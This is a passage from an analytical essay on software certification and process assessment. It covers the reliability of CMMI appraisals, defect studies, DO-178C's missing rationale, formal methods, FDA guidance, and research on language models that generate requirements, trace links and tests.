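The company first chooses which part of itself to have appraised, for example one division. It engages a certified lead appraiser, who heads a team of at least four people, according to the CMMI Institute. The team examines only a sample of projects. For each practice, it looks at documents, such as a project plan or the record of a review, and interviews staff to find out whether they work as the documents describe. The team then decides which of the model's goals the organisation satisfies and combines these judgements into a single level. The rating is valid for three years.

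Appraisers used to find more of the evidence themselves. Under SCAMPI, the appraisal method introduced with CMMI, the organisation collects evidence for each practice beforehand and the appraisal team checks it. A book chapter from InformIT calls this change "From Discovery to Verification". It saves time, but it also lets the organisation choose most of what the appraisers see.

El Emam and Goldenson reviewed research on whether different assessors reach the same result. In assessments under a related international standard, ISO/IEC 15504, independent teams agreed sufficiently well on at least three-quarters of the ratings studied, which is respectable for a method that depends so much on judgement. But two teams that read the same carefully chosen documents should agree even if the documents are misleading. El Emam and Goldenson illustrate the general difference between consistency and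 accuracy with a fuel gauge that always shows five litres too many.

### Preparing for the appraisers

O'Connell found that some contractors distorted the early evaluations by giving deliberately vague answers or too much detail, putting forward unsuitable sample projects, or coaching their staff.

Before any of these, a company chooses what to have appraised. A company with ten divisions can put forward its best one, then advertise the result in a way that lets customers assume it applies to all ten. Early users of the CMM could also steer appraisers towards well-run projects within that division. The result might accurately describe the sampled projects but still be a poor guide to the team that will write the customer's software.

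Staff can also fill in records late. Suppose the process calls for a peer review of each design, and a project has skipped eight reviews. A month before the appraisal, its engineers could hold all eight in an afternoon, or just fill in the forms. Either way, the appraisers would find eight signed forms. Comparing the forms with the dates in the project's version records might reveal that they were completed late.

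Even a genuine record may not show how well people did the work. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, observed that people can hold peer reviews consistently and still go through the material faster than recommended. An appraiser who only counts review forms would miss this, but most forms record the document's size and the time spent, so an appraiser could calculate the review rate.

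Motorola provides an unusually clear case of a grade for documents alone. In November 1995, outside assessors placed its Government Electronics Division at level 4. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) reports that they also rated the division's policies and procedures at level 5 "without verifying project implementation". Diaz and Sligo, both Motorola employees, were open about this distinction, but a customer who heard only about the level 5 rating would have been misled.

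Interviews are supposed to expose such gaps, but a manager can tell staff what the appraisers will ask and which document to mention. *The 2001 High Maturity Workshop* (Paulk and Chrissis, 2002) reproduces an account by Judah Mogilensky, a lead assessor who responded to this problem by also watching how people behaved outside the interviews, including how managers acted while arranging the assessment. He borrowed the idea from family therapists, who notice who telephones first and where people sit. He used these observations only to confirm or question the official evidence, which seems wise, since an appraiser's impressions can be wrong too.

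The company also pays for the appraisal, and may prefer to rehire an appraiser who gave it the level it wanted. In August 2002, Route Fifty's editorial *Maintain control* warned federal buyers that a level was much easier to claim than to verify, because the levels were awarded by SEI-certified auditors and not by the institute. Lenient appraisers can lose their certification, but only if somebody checks their work, which is less certain than another contract from a pleased customer.

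El Emam and Goldenson describe a survey of 26 experienced assessors on what makes ratings reliable. 92% thought the lead assessor's experience strongly affected reliability, but only 12% thought the same about whether assessors came from inside or outside the organisation. The assessors may have underestimated this second factor, since El Emam and Goldenson also found that some studies of mixed teams had detected a systematic difference between inside and outside assessors.

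### Criticism from outside and inside the SEI

*A critical look at software capability evaluations* (Bollinger and McGowan, 1991) is the best-known early attack on the evaluations that the Defense Department used to compare contractors. It criticised the grading system as unfair and too narrow a basis for judging a software organisation. Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied in *Comments on 'a critical look'* that the article had a serious flaw, and pointed to the SEI's instructions to evaluators about contract awards.

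The dispute was about both the grades and how buyers used them. Eighteen years later, in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (2009) recalled that evaluators had worked out a level from 85 yes/no questions, "an astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts. By then they had become more favourable and called CMMI the best current answer to what an important software project needs as a minimum, but they insisted that success takes much more than following a process.

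The SEI's own specialists had doubts about the top grades. In March 2001 the SEI held a workshop for organisations at levels 4 and 5 and the people who had assessed them. One working group, led by Mogilensky, discussed whether a large share of these organisations, perhaps even most, were "really just good Level 3 organizations". The group did not answer the question, and said the perception that ratings varied unacceptably might or might not be true, since nobody had collected the data to settle it.

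They did agree on why the ratings could be unreliable. The CMM did not spell out what levels 4 and 5 required, and assessors had no agreed interpretation. Assessors needed no special qualification to award these levels, and the compulsory introductory course barely covered them. Nobody systematically checked the results for accuracy. The SEI kept the assessors' findings but had not analysed their quality for any level. The members worried that this encouraged "level-grabbing", in which an organisation asks "what is the least I can get away with and still pass".

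This is strong evidence that the system had few safeguards, because the people describing the problem ran it or earned their living from it. The evidence doesn't show how many ratings were wrong. The workshop had 48 participants, and Paulk and Chrissis count 132 organisations with a reported level of 4 or 5 at the time.

In his later interview with TechTarget, Curtis said that some assessments "weren't accurate" and that when an outsourcing company claims level 5, a customer has to ask who did the assessment. But he thought that the SEI was getting better control of its appraisers and that a growing share of the results were accurate. He also said that a mature process does not mean a defect-free product, and that CMMI "is not a quality standard".

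### Changes to the rules

In 2006 the SEI addressed several of these complaints. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMMI v1.2 Upgrade Training* (2006) explains that an appraisal's official record now had to identify the projects included and excluded, and the percentage of the organisation they represented. For levels 4 and 5, the appraisers had to list the parts of the process that staff managed statistically. The lead appraiser had to sign a statement that the sample was representative, and the customer had to authorise the SEI to conduct audits. Ratings now expired after three years; previously, a company could keep advertising an old one.

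The CMMI Working Group (2012), an industry group, complained that repeating an expensive appraisal every three years takes money away from improving the process and may bring little in return. Its members were proposing a different appraisal method, so they had a reason to stress the cost. But the objection is sound if the staff already know what needs fixing.

Since 2019, companies have had much less freedom to choose which projects are appraised. They submit a list of all the projects in the chosen unit, and a computer system picks the sample. A blog post by Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2021) explains that the system also picks which practices the team will examine on each project, so a company can't prepare one model project for the whole appraisal.

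Under the policy in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025), the lead appraiser must request the sample of projects between 35 and 60 days before the appraisal begins. Staff on the selected projects therefore have about five weeks or more to find missing records, or to create them. The customer may ask for a specific project to be in the sample. The lead appraiser can reject the first two samples, but must accept the third or start again with a new appraisal record.

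These rejections could affect the result. Suppose a company lists 20 projects, three of them badly run, and the system picks four. The chance that the first sample contains none of the three is 49%. If the appraiser rejected every sample that included a badly run project, the chance of getting one without any within three attempts would be 87%. The policy doesn't list acceptable reasons for a rejection, though it refers appraisers to the method's main rule book for further requirements. An appraiser who breaks the policy can lose certification, and the institute can withdraw the published result.

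A random sample can represent only the list it is drawn from, and the company still decides which unit to put forward. Random selection also doesn't prevent coached interviews or change who pays the appraiser.

The current version of the model, V3.0, came out in 2023. ISACA added data management, people management and virtual work as subject areas. The American IT company TurningPoint (2026) announced in September that it had reached level 5 for development and level 3 for services under V3.0, so a company can hold two levels at once.

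A customer who receives a supplier's level 5 certificate can no longer simply look up what the supplier had to do to earn it. According to Ask the CMMI Appraiser's *ISACA Changes their IP policy regarding CMMI* (2025), the wording of the practices in V3.0 is proprietary, and nobody may share it with people who lack a licence. The post adds that many of the practices are the same as in version 1.3, which taxpayers had funded and which was in effect public.

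ISACA has also extended the approach to organisations' use of AI, with a separate model, CMMI AIM. In November 2026, the Indian IT company Infosys (2026) announced that it was the first organisation to reach level 5 on it. According to ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference*, Infosys had tested the model as a pilot organisation and contributed to its content and assessment method. The rating may be deserved, but this involvement gave Infosys an advantage over companies that had no part in developing the model.

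### Falling defect counts at Motorola

The most striking figures in favour of higher levels come from Diaz and Sligo's article, which compared 34 projects at different levels within Motorola's Government Electronics Division.

| Level | Projects | Defects per million assembly-equivalent lines of code | Productivity relative to level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | No figure | No figure |
| 2 | 9 | 890 | 1.0 |
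| 3 | 5 | 411 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 | 2.8 |

Assembly-equivalent lines are used to compare code in different languages. By this measure, defects fell by roughly half at each step. Diaz and Sligo calculated that a typical project of 100,000 ordinary lines would have 445 defects at level 2 and 63 at level 5. At 16 hours of work per defect and $100 an hour, having fewer defects would save $611,200, compared with about $90,000 spent on process improvement.

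Every quarter, each project team scored its own activities from 1 to 10. A project reached a level if its average score in every required area was at least 7. Teams may well have given themselves higher scores because their project was going well.

Motorola also used an unusual definition of a defect, counting only problems that escape the phase of work in which they arose. A programmer's mistake doesn't count if a colleague spots it in a code review the next day, but it does if a tester finds it a month later. Better reviews therefore lower the figure even if programmers make just as many mistakes. That is a benefit, since early repairs are cheaper, but customers care more about the problems that remain at delivery, which the table doesn't cover.

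Most of the projects were also unfinished. Diaz and Sligo allowed for this by counting code in proportion to the work completed. But testing comes late and exposes many problems that earlier checks missed, so a half-finished project has probably found fewer than half of its defects. If the level 5 projects were less complete on average, they would look better than they were.

Motorola was running two other campaigns at the time, one for quality and one for speed, and Diaz and Sligo say that the improvements were not entirely due to the CMM. They also reported that projects at level 3 were slower and less productive than those at level 2, an unfavourable result that makes the article more credible. They thought teams were absorbing too many new practices at once, and concluded that level 3 was the least beneficial level for an organisation to aim at.

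### Twenty years of defects at one company

In a much more careful study, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012), Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter analysed 7,545 defects from an inventory management system. A division of an information technology company had developed the system's 7.7 million lines of code for one customer over 20 years, rising from level 1 to level 5 in that time. Testers found 6,190 of the defects before the customer accepted the software (development defects), and users found the other 1,355 afterwards (production defects).

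The data were better than Motorola's in several ways. Teams from outside the division carried out all the appraisals. The developer and the customer checked each other's defect reports and severity ratings. Before work began, both also assessed how complex each project was and how clear its requirements were. All the projects used the same programming language, and none reused code. The experience, size and turnover of the teams made no significant difference to the result.

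Harter and colleagues tested whether a defect, once found, was less likely to be severe at higher levels, not whether there were fewer defects. A severe defect was one that crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. They used a probit regression, a statistical model for yes/no outcomes, and adjusted for each project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements. For an otherwise average project, each extra level lowered the chance that a defect was severe by about 14 percentage points for production defects and just under 3 points for development defects.

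The model's predictions for different kinds of project vary a great deal.

| Kind of project | Severe share of development defects, level 1 to level 5 | Severe share of production defects, level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 64% to 53% | 80% to 26% |
| Complex | 66% to 45% | 83% to 17% |
| Simple | 61% to 60% | 77% to 37% |
| Large | 69% to 44% | 81% to 20% |
| Small | 58% to 61% | 79% to 33% |
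| Clear requirements | 64% to 47% | 78% to 24% |
| Unclear requirements | 63% to 59% | 82% to 29% |

Large and complex projects benefited most, which makes sense because coordination and reviews matter more when nobody can keep the whole design in their head. A mature process did little to reduce development defects when the requirements were unclear. Harter and colleagues argue that a disciplined team can't build the right thing if nobody has established what that is. The clarity of the requirements didn't significantly change the benefit for production defects, however. The development result is still discouraging for safety-critical software, where faulty requirements cause most of the known failures.

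The share of defects that are severe can fall even as their number rises. If a project goes from 100 defects with 60 severe to 200 defects with 80 severe, the share drops from 60% to 40%, but users face 20 more severe defects. Harter and colleagues report the reverse at Hewlett-Packard, where an improvement programme cut defects per line of code to a sixth over nine years, but critical and serious ones only to two-fifths. For example, 600 defects with 150 severe would become 100 defects with 60 severe. The severe share would rise from 25% to 60%, although the software would clearly be better.

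Other work suggests that total defects fell with maturity as well. *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, an extended abstract by Harter and Slaughter (2000), covers about 33 products that a company's systems integration division developed over 12 years. Higher maturity went with better quality during development, acceptance testing and use. The direct link was weakest for quality in use, where it was borderline significant, though products that did well in earlier stages also tended to do well in use. Another article that year, by Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, reached a similar conclusion about overall defect rates. The division in the extended abstract fits the description of the one in the 2012 study, so these studies probably use overlapping data from one company and don't confirm each other independently.

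The result for production defects is fairly robust, since it appears even in the unadjusted data. The result for development defects is much more fragile. Without adjustment, the correlation between maturity and severity was almost zero (-0.009). The effect became significant only after Harter and colleagues let the effect of maturity vary by type of project, and then only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed test, the probability of such a result by chance would be about 6%, just above the customary 5% limit.

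The evidence is also less extensive than the number of defects suggests. Judging from Harter and colleagues' averages, the defects came from roughly 70 products, and all the defects in a product share the same maturity score. Those scores depended on a handful of appraisals of a single division. Half of the production defects came from products developed at about level 2 or below, so the predictions for level 5 depend on a smaller part of the data.

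The biggest difficulty is that the division's level generally rose over the years, so anything else that improved over the same period could have produced the same pattern. The developers and the customer spent two decades learning about inventory systems and about each other. Testing tools presumably got better. People may also have begun to use the word "severe" differently, although both sides followed a written procedure.

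The division fell back once, from level 3 to level 2 in the thirteenth year, and recovered in the fourteenth. If more defects were severe during that year and fewer afterwards, a steady trend could not explain the change. Harter and colleagues say that severity and maturity moved in opposite directions over the whole period, but their regression doesn't estimate the effect of this reversal separately. Even a clear jump in severe defects might have had another cause, such as the loss of key staff, that lowered both the maturity level and the quality of the code.

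### Comparisons between many projects

Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density*, compared the defect density of 61 projects, meaning the number of delivered defects relative to the size of the software. Projects developed under CMMI differed slightly from the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the CMMI projects, those at level 1 had a significantly higher defect density than those at level 3. They concluded that the process does affect quality, but less than one might expect.

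The first result is weaker evidence against CMMI than it seems. The CMMI group included projects at level 1, which has no requirements, and including them would have hidden part of any benefit at higher levels. Defect density also varies so much between projects that a sample of 61 could easily be too small to detect a moderate difference. The second result needs caution too. Five levels make ten possible pairs, and if Shah and colleagues tested them all without correcting for multiple comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive could be around 40%.

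El Emam and Goldenson's review of earlier studies also reports mixed results. McGarry and others studied 15 projects in a single organisation and found no strong evidence that better ratings went with better performance, although the results all pointed in the expected direction. Another study, which adjusted for program size and staff ability, found fewer delivered defects where teams followed more of the CMM's practices. The gains became smaller as teams adopted more practices, which could mean that the basic practices matter most, or just that defects are harder to reduce when few remain.

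Agrawal and Chari's 2007 article on effort, quality and development time covered only level 5 projects, so it can't show whether level 5 is better than level 3. Harter and colleagues cite it among studies that link larger projects to more defects, which is a good reason to adjust for project size when comparing levels.

Programmers' ability is harder to adjust for. Paulk, who had helped write the CMM, studied its effect in his dissertation, using data from a course in which working programmers wrote a series of small programs while adopting more disciplined methods. Ability, program size and discipline all had a significant effect on quality, but years of experience and programming language did not. Programmers in the top quarter improved more than twofold as they moved from improvised to disciplined methods, and those in the bottom quarter improved more than fourfold.

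This supports the idea behind the CMM more directly than most company data do, because Paulk could follow the same people as their methods changed. But the students also got practice during the course, which would have improved their work anyway. If he identified the weakest quarter from their early programs, some had just started badly and would have improved without any new method. Small programs written alone also involve no coordination between teams, which is much of what the CMM covers.

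Paulk's finding about ability also makes the company studies harder to interpret. If companies with mature processes attract better programmers, they will have fewer defects even if the processes have no effect. Companies that seek a high level may also have richer customers, longer schedules or more interest in quality to begin with.

An organisation with hardly any process will probably prevent some defects by adopting basic practices such as planning, version control and peer review. That fits the difference between levels 1 and 3 in Shah and colleagues' data, the diminishing gains in the earlier studies and Paulk's results for weaker programmers. The evidence for further improvement at levels 4 and 5 comes mainly from Motorola and the inventory system, each a single-company case. The FAA's example worksheets give a good capability assessment very little weight, and nothing in these studies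 suggests it should count for much more.

### Whose results get into print

All these studies depend on companies that were willing to share their data. El Emam and Goldenson point out that a company that has failed to improve, or got worse, is unlikely to publicise it, and every case study they cite is a success story. Companies with poor processes also seldom keep accurate defect records, so a company that tried the CMM and gave up may have nothing to publish even if it wants to.

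Even a useless method could accumulate an impressive set of case studies this way. Suppose 300 companies adopt it, and by luck one in six has at least 30% fewer defects two years later. If only those 50 write articles, a reader will find 50 successes and no failures. The CMM is probably not useless, but we can't judge how well it works from the number of success stories.

Capers Jones reported 90% fewer defects at the top of his firm's own seven-level maturity scale than at the bottom. According to El Emam and Goldenson, the firm estimated defect levels for clients that kept no records by matching them with similar clients that did. If the firm considered maturity when judging similarity, the matching could have produced some of the difference. El Emam and Goldenson considered the method defensible because the firm's database was so large.

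El Emam and Goldenson had a connection to the subject, since Goldenson worked at the SEI. They thought the evidence supported process assessments overall, but they said that none of the studies they reviewed established that better processes had caused better performance.

The most recent large collection of results comes from the CMMI Institute, which sells the model. Its *CMMI Technical Report* (May 2026) covers performance results from 2020 to 2025 and includes a section on quality. The data come from the appraisals. ISACA's article about earlier results, *CMMI performance continues to impress, improve*, called those results "frankly, amazing" and explained that appraisal teams fill in a standard template of performance objectives.

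A consistent template makes the reports easier to compare, and six years of them could be useful to researchers. But a company that has paid for an appraisal has an incentive to report progress, and one that abandons CMMI before its next appraisal drops out of the data. Companies can also set modest objectives, so meeting one doesn't necessarily mean having fewer defects. To estimate what CMMI itself contributes, researchers would need the same figures from similar companies that don't use it, and defect counts from customers as well as suppliers.

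## Attempts to keep documents tied to the software

Nobody knows how many defects the documents behind a DO-178C approval or a CMMI level prevent. Engineers and regulators have tried to make these documents harder to fake or leave out of date. They have written down the reasons behind a standard's objectives, put requirements into a form that a program can check, rebuilt the evidence after every change, and asked companies for fewer documents.

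### The missing reasons in DO-178C

DO-178C specifies what a project must show but seldom explains why that is enough. In 2012 the FAA and NASA agreed to reconstruct the reasoning. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out the whole standard as an assurance case, dividing each step into a conclusion, the premises that support it, and a warrant, which is the reason the premises are sufficient. They kept to the standard's own wording and did not invent reasons where it gave none.

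At Level D, the top conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two premises, that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Neither premise is about safety, so the inference depends on the separate safety process to supply adequate requirements. Holloway and Graydon think some of the standard's critics have never noticed this dependence.

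Three objectives support the first premise at Level D, including "High-level requirements comply with system requirements". Level C adds more objectives for this premise, and Level B adds another and requires an independent check of compliance.

| Software level | What the project must show about its high-level requirements | Reason the standard gives for why this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| D | They comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and have trace links to the system requirements | None |
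| C | They are also verifiable, follow the project's standards and use accurate algorithms | None |
| B | They also suit the target computer, and someone other than the developer has checked compliance, accuracy and algorithms | A general statement in a companion document that independence can help |
| A | Nothing further | None |

The only warrant Holloway and Graydon could write for Level D was that showing compliance, accuracy and consistency, and traceability "is sufficient for Level D software". If three results are enough to show that the requirements are satisfactory, it isn't obvious why Level C needs six. They conclude that the answer depends on the details of a particular project. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and they disagreed even more about why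 an objective applies at one level and not another.

The reconstruction also showed that DO-178C calls for every item of data to be complete but has no objective requiring anyone to show that the requirements are complete. The smoke-warning specification that overlooked two failed sensors would therefore pass. Some assessors may ask for proof of completeness anyway. Holloway and Graydon suggest this could partly explain why companies report such different amounts of work to gain approval.

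A project team can write the missing warrant itself. For the smoke warning, it might read, "The requirements comply with the one-minute limit because smoke reaches the sensors within 40 seconds, the software waits 5 and the display takes at most 10." Anyone who later raises the wait to 12 seconds can see which sum to redo, whereas a checklist entry that reads "Complies: yes" doesn't show the calculation. Somebody still has to reread the argument after each change, and critics of safety cases would add that its author wants it to succeed.

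Mike DeWalt, the FAA's retired chief scientist for software, and other specialists checked the reconstruction against DO-178C, and audiences at two conferences raised no strong doubts. This is good evidence that the standard lacks these reasons. Nobody has tested whether engineers who know the reasons make fewer mistakes.

### Requirements that a program can check

In *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews*, Appéré and Bello count 31 objectives for reviews and analyses in DO-178C. If a project writes its requirements in ordinary language and uses tools only on the source code, people have to meet at least 29 of these objectives by reading. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, lets projects replace some of the reading with mathematical analysis if the requirements are in a notation with an exact meaning.

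A tool can find conflicts between requirements written in such a notation, as two of the smoke-warning requirements show. Under the first, the warning must be on if two of the three sensors have read above the threshold for five seconds. Under the second, it must stay on until the crew press reset. Suppose the engineers formalise the second so that reset turns the warning off. A tool can then report a conflict, because if the crew press reset while the hold is still full of smoke, the warning must be on under the first requirement and off under the second. The English sentences look compatible, and a reviewer could easily approve both.

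The missing requirement for two failed sensors is harder to find. A tool could find it if an engineer first wrote down a broader property, such as "smoke in the hold always leads to a warning, even if any two sensors fail". The tool would then produce a case in which only one sensor is working and the warning stays off. But an engineer who thinks of writing that property has already nearly found the omission. Formal analysis is good at finding contradictions, but it finds omissions only when somebody has stated a property that they would violate.

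Programmers can also put formal requirements into the code. In SPARK, the restricted form of Ada, a programmer can attach a contract to a function, stating what must be true when the function finishes. For the overspeed warning, the contract might state that the warning is on exactly when the speed is at least 340 knots. A proof tool checks the code for every possible speed, and the proof fails if the programmer types ">" instead of "≥". As long as the team reruns the proof after each change, the contract can't go out of date unnoticed, as a paragraph in a design document can. But the proof would succeed if someone had copied the contract from the faulty code.

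Tests can also serve as specifications. "At 340 knots the warning is on" is both a requirement and a check, and writing it takes no mathematics. Lethbridge and colleagues found that engineers also keep tests fairly current. But examples don't specify what should happen between or beyond them. A program that stores the speed in nine bits would pass tests at 339, 340 and 341 knots, but at 512 knots the stored speed would wrap round to zero and the warning would switch off.

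DO-333 states that formal methods reduce the total work on a project by finding errors early. Appéré and Bello repeat this claim without measurements on the blog of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. German's low anomaly rate for SPARK fits the claim, though it may partly reflect the teams that chose the language. Formal notation has a clearer rationale than most of DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon redid the Level D argument for projects that use DO-333. The three premises stayed the same, but each now had a stated justification.

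### Evidence from every build

Many teams have a system that compiles and tests the software automatically after each change. The same system can rerun proofs, rebuild the traceability matrix and store the results with the exact version of the code. DO-178C doesn't prevent this. Appéré and Bello point out that a project can leave its review records in a database and never export them as documents, provided the authority can consult them.

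This prevents one common fault, filing an old test result with a new program, but the records can still be wrong. If nobody tells the programmer that the smoke wait has been shortened, as in the earlier example, the old test still passes and the system produces a new matrix every night that is complete but misleading.

Prose is harder to regenerate, as the example of the programming language Rust shows. To use a compiler for safety-critical software, a company normally has to qualify it, which means giving assessors evidence that it works as described. The companies Ferrous Systems and AdaCore therefore wrote a description, the Ferrocene Language Specification, named after Ferrous Systems' version of the Rust compiler. According to Ferrous Systems' *The Ferrocene Language Specification is here*, the specification documents what the existing compiler does. If the two differ, the company changes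 the specification.

This specification was openly written after the code. Because the rule settles every disagreement in the compiler's favour, the text stays accurate, but a reader can't use it to decide whether the compiler is wrong. The Rust Project, which develops the language and now publishes the specification, follows the same rule and leaves decisions about how Rust should behave to its usual process. Comparing the text with the compiler can still be useful if a mismatch leads someone to ask which behaviour the designers wanted.

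One of Ferrous Systems' managing directors wrote in an online discussion, *Rust Adopting Ferrocene Language Specification*, that the specification was good enough to certify the compiler but "absolutely insufficient to implement a Rust compiler". Other organisations have found the document useful, although that description sounds like paper-based compliance. *Adopting the FLS* (TC, 2025) reports that Ferrous Systems used it successfully to qualify compilers, and that other companies then began to rely on it for their own qualification work. The Rust Project adopted it in March 2025.

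Keeping the FLS, a specification of Rust, current takes people as well as software. In 2025 the Rust Project set a goal of finding enough capacity for the updates. A later goal, *Stabilize FLS Release Cadence*, is to publish each version within six weeks of the matching compiler, so that safety assessors have a current text. New stable versions of Rust also come out every six weeks, so a specification that takes the full six weeks will appear just as the next compiler does. This delay is less of a problem for safety projects, which normally stay with one compiler version for years and mainly need to know which version the text describes.

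### Regulators who ask for less paper

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalized in September 2025, lets medical device manufacturers keep fewer records for some of their software. Craven's *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (2025) reported that the final text had more examples and a section of definitions, but that the agency had not adopted suggestions to align it more closely with similar guidance.

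After a little over four months, on 3 February 2026, the FDA replaced that text with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). An amended regulation, which takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO 13485, had taken effect the day before. Both versions of the guidance cover software that companies use to make devices or run their quality systems. They don't cover the software inside a device, so they don't ease the requirements for a company that writes the program for a pacemaker.

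Under the 2026 guidance, the manufacturer first asks whether a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe. For example, a program might order materials and send them to the production line. The FDA doesn't consider the risk from a wrong delivery high if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it does if the program also does the checking. For high risks, a manufacturer might write out test steps and expected results in advance. For lower risks, testers can explore the program freely, sometimes without a test plan.

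In either case the company records what the software is for, the risk analysis, what it tested, the problems it found, its conclusion, and who did the work and when. It needn't collect more evidence than the risk calls for, and the FDA prefers the software's own logs to screenshots and paper copies. One sample record covers a spreadsheet that graphs faulty products. The tester typed text into a field meant for numbers, which caused an error. The company restricted the field to numbers, and the repeated test passed. The record takes about a page, but it is better evidence that someone tried to break the spreadsheet than a longer set of signed forms marked "passed" would be.

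The approach depends heavily on the first question, which the manufacturer answers for itself. A company that underestimates a risk will do less testing as well as less paperwork. The FDA writes that its recommendations "correlate to higher-quality outcomes", but gives no figures with that statement. The guidance is too recent for anyone to know whether it has changed the number of faulty devices.

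Aviation has moved more cautiously. Applicants who propose an alternative to DO-178C still have to persuade the FAA that it is adequate. When Holloway and Graydon published their report in January 2018, the FAA was drafting a minimal set of "overarching properties" as the basis for an optional alternative route to approval. Their reconstruction of DO-178C had contributed to the first draft, and the agency was exploring assurance cases as a way to judge whether a product had the properties.

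A short list of properties would let a project omit documents that do not help it. Assessors would have to use more judgement, because they would be deciding whether an unfamiliar argument is convincing rather than checking that 71 familiar results are present. The committee could not agree on the reasons for its own objectives, which suggests that assessors would often disagree.

### Requirements, links and tests from language models

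Language models can produce certification documents cheaply. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes AI agents that write requirements, code, tests and six kinds of audit document, including a traceability matrix and a log of the reasons for decisions. In a trial, the agents produced a test system for electronic hardware with about 500 lines of code, 8 requirements and 54 tests. An engineer spent about four hours on each of two rounds of work, and the computing for the first round cost $4.38. Koch and Wellbrock estimated that a conventional team would need 24 hours for the compliance documents alone.

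The framework's developers tested it on one small program and counted a document as a success if it was present and complete. No outside auditor examined the results. All the requirements passed their tests in the first round, but the second round had more tests, and a separate checking agent found ten problems in it, six of them major. As a sensible precaution, the agent that writes the tests is given only the requirements, not the code.

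*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often requirements written by a language model are wrong. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote requirements for two existing programs of about 24,000 and 28,000 lines, and doctoral students checked them against lines of code that another agent had picked out. The students rejected seven of the 114 requirements that the model presented as implemented. Six of the seven came from a program written by undergraduates, and one from a well-maintained messaging application.

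The wording was worse. After a second and third round of checking, 38 of 155 requirements that should have been well written had faults such as ambiguity or several demands in one sentence. The students often disagreed about these faults, not all of which would cause trouble in practice.

The 6% error rate is low, but the students were checking whether the code does what the requirement says, and a requirement copied from faulty code would pass that check. Another part of the study is more relevant to missing functions. Korn and colleagues asked the model for requirements that the code did not clearly implement, and it wrote 41. Their precision and recall figures suggest that the students found 38 of these in the code. The model was much better at describing what the code did than at proposing something it lacked, although it had been told to work from the code and had no other information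 about what users needed.

*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to link requirements to code. Older methods first search for files whose wording resembles a requirement, then use a model to judge each one. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave the model the entire codebase. They also tried a debate in which one agent argues that files belong to a requirement, another argues that they don't, and a third decides. They compared the results with the links supplied with three public datasets. One of these, Dronology, is an aerospace program with 57 requirements, 184 code files and 393 known links.

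| Method, on Dronology | Links proposed | Correct | Wrong | Known links missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, then judge each file | 206 | 95 | 111 | 298 |
| Whole codebase, cautious instructions | 227 | 101 | 126 | 292 |
| Whole codebase, instructions to miss as little as possible | 1,499 | 274 | 1,225 | 119 |
| Debate, with the same instructions | 752 | 198 | 554 | 195 |

The most thorough method missed 30% of the known links, and more than four in five of the links it proposed were wrong. Checking its roughly 1,500 proposals at two minutes each would take an engineer 50 hours. That is far less work than comparing all 10,488 possible pairs, but an engineer who tires after 300 and accepts the rest will add many plausible but wrong links to the matrix. Some proposals counted as wrong may be real links that nobody recorded, and newer models would probably do better. *TraceLLM* (2026)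 treats such tools as a way to narrow an analyst's search, not to replace the analyst.

The automotive system TVR scored much higher, though on an easier problem. *ReqToCode* reports that TVR was 98.87% accurate at judging whether existing links were valid. All the links joined requirements to other requirements in a single project and concerned two kinds of fault message. For each new link, the system also showed the model similar links already known to be right or wrong. A company with thousands of carefully checked links might get comparable results, but one that needs a tool because its links are in disorder won't have those examples.

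Tests raise the most serious problem. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 past changes to three open-source projects and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests did not catch. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code, with up to six attempts to get each test to pass. The researchers ran every test on both the faulty and the correct version, so no human judgement was involved.

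Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. These tests are harmful because a programmer who later repairs the fault will see a test fail and may undo the repair. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault, and in ordinary use the usual tools would discard even those, because they discard any test that fails on the current code. After several further changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests would still fail if the fault were repaired.

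The faults were artificial, and Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who accepts every test without reading it, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a careful team would see. Still, it is fairly clear that the problem arose because the model's main evidence of what the program should do was the code itself.

Models can do better if they start from the requirement. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment with ten real bugs in a Java library. Researchers wrote a plain-language requirement for each bug, and five models had to work out the expected results without seeing the code. The models' answers agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. The sample was very small, and the researchers knew about each bug when they wrote its requirement. The result still supports the precaution that Koch and Wellbrock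 took, which conventional testers are also supposed to take.

### A script as the independent reviewer

For many objectives at Levels A and B, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to do the checking. The V-Model Extension is a tool that uses AI to write requirements, designs and test plans. The *DO-178C* page of its manual says that its validation scripts "inherently provide this independence" because simple pattern-matching programs calculate the coverage figures, not the AI that wrote the documents.

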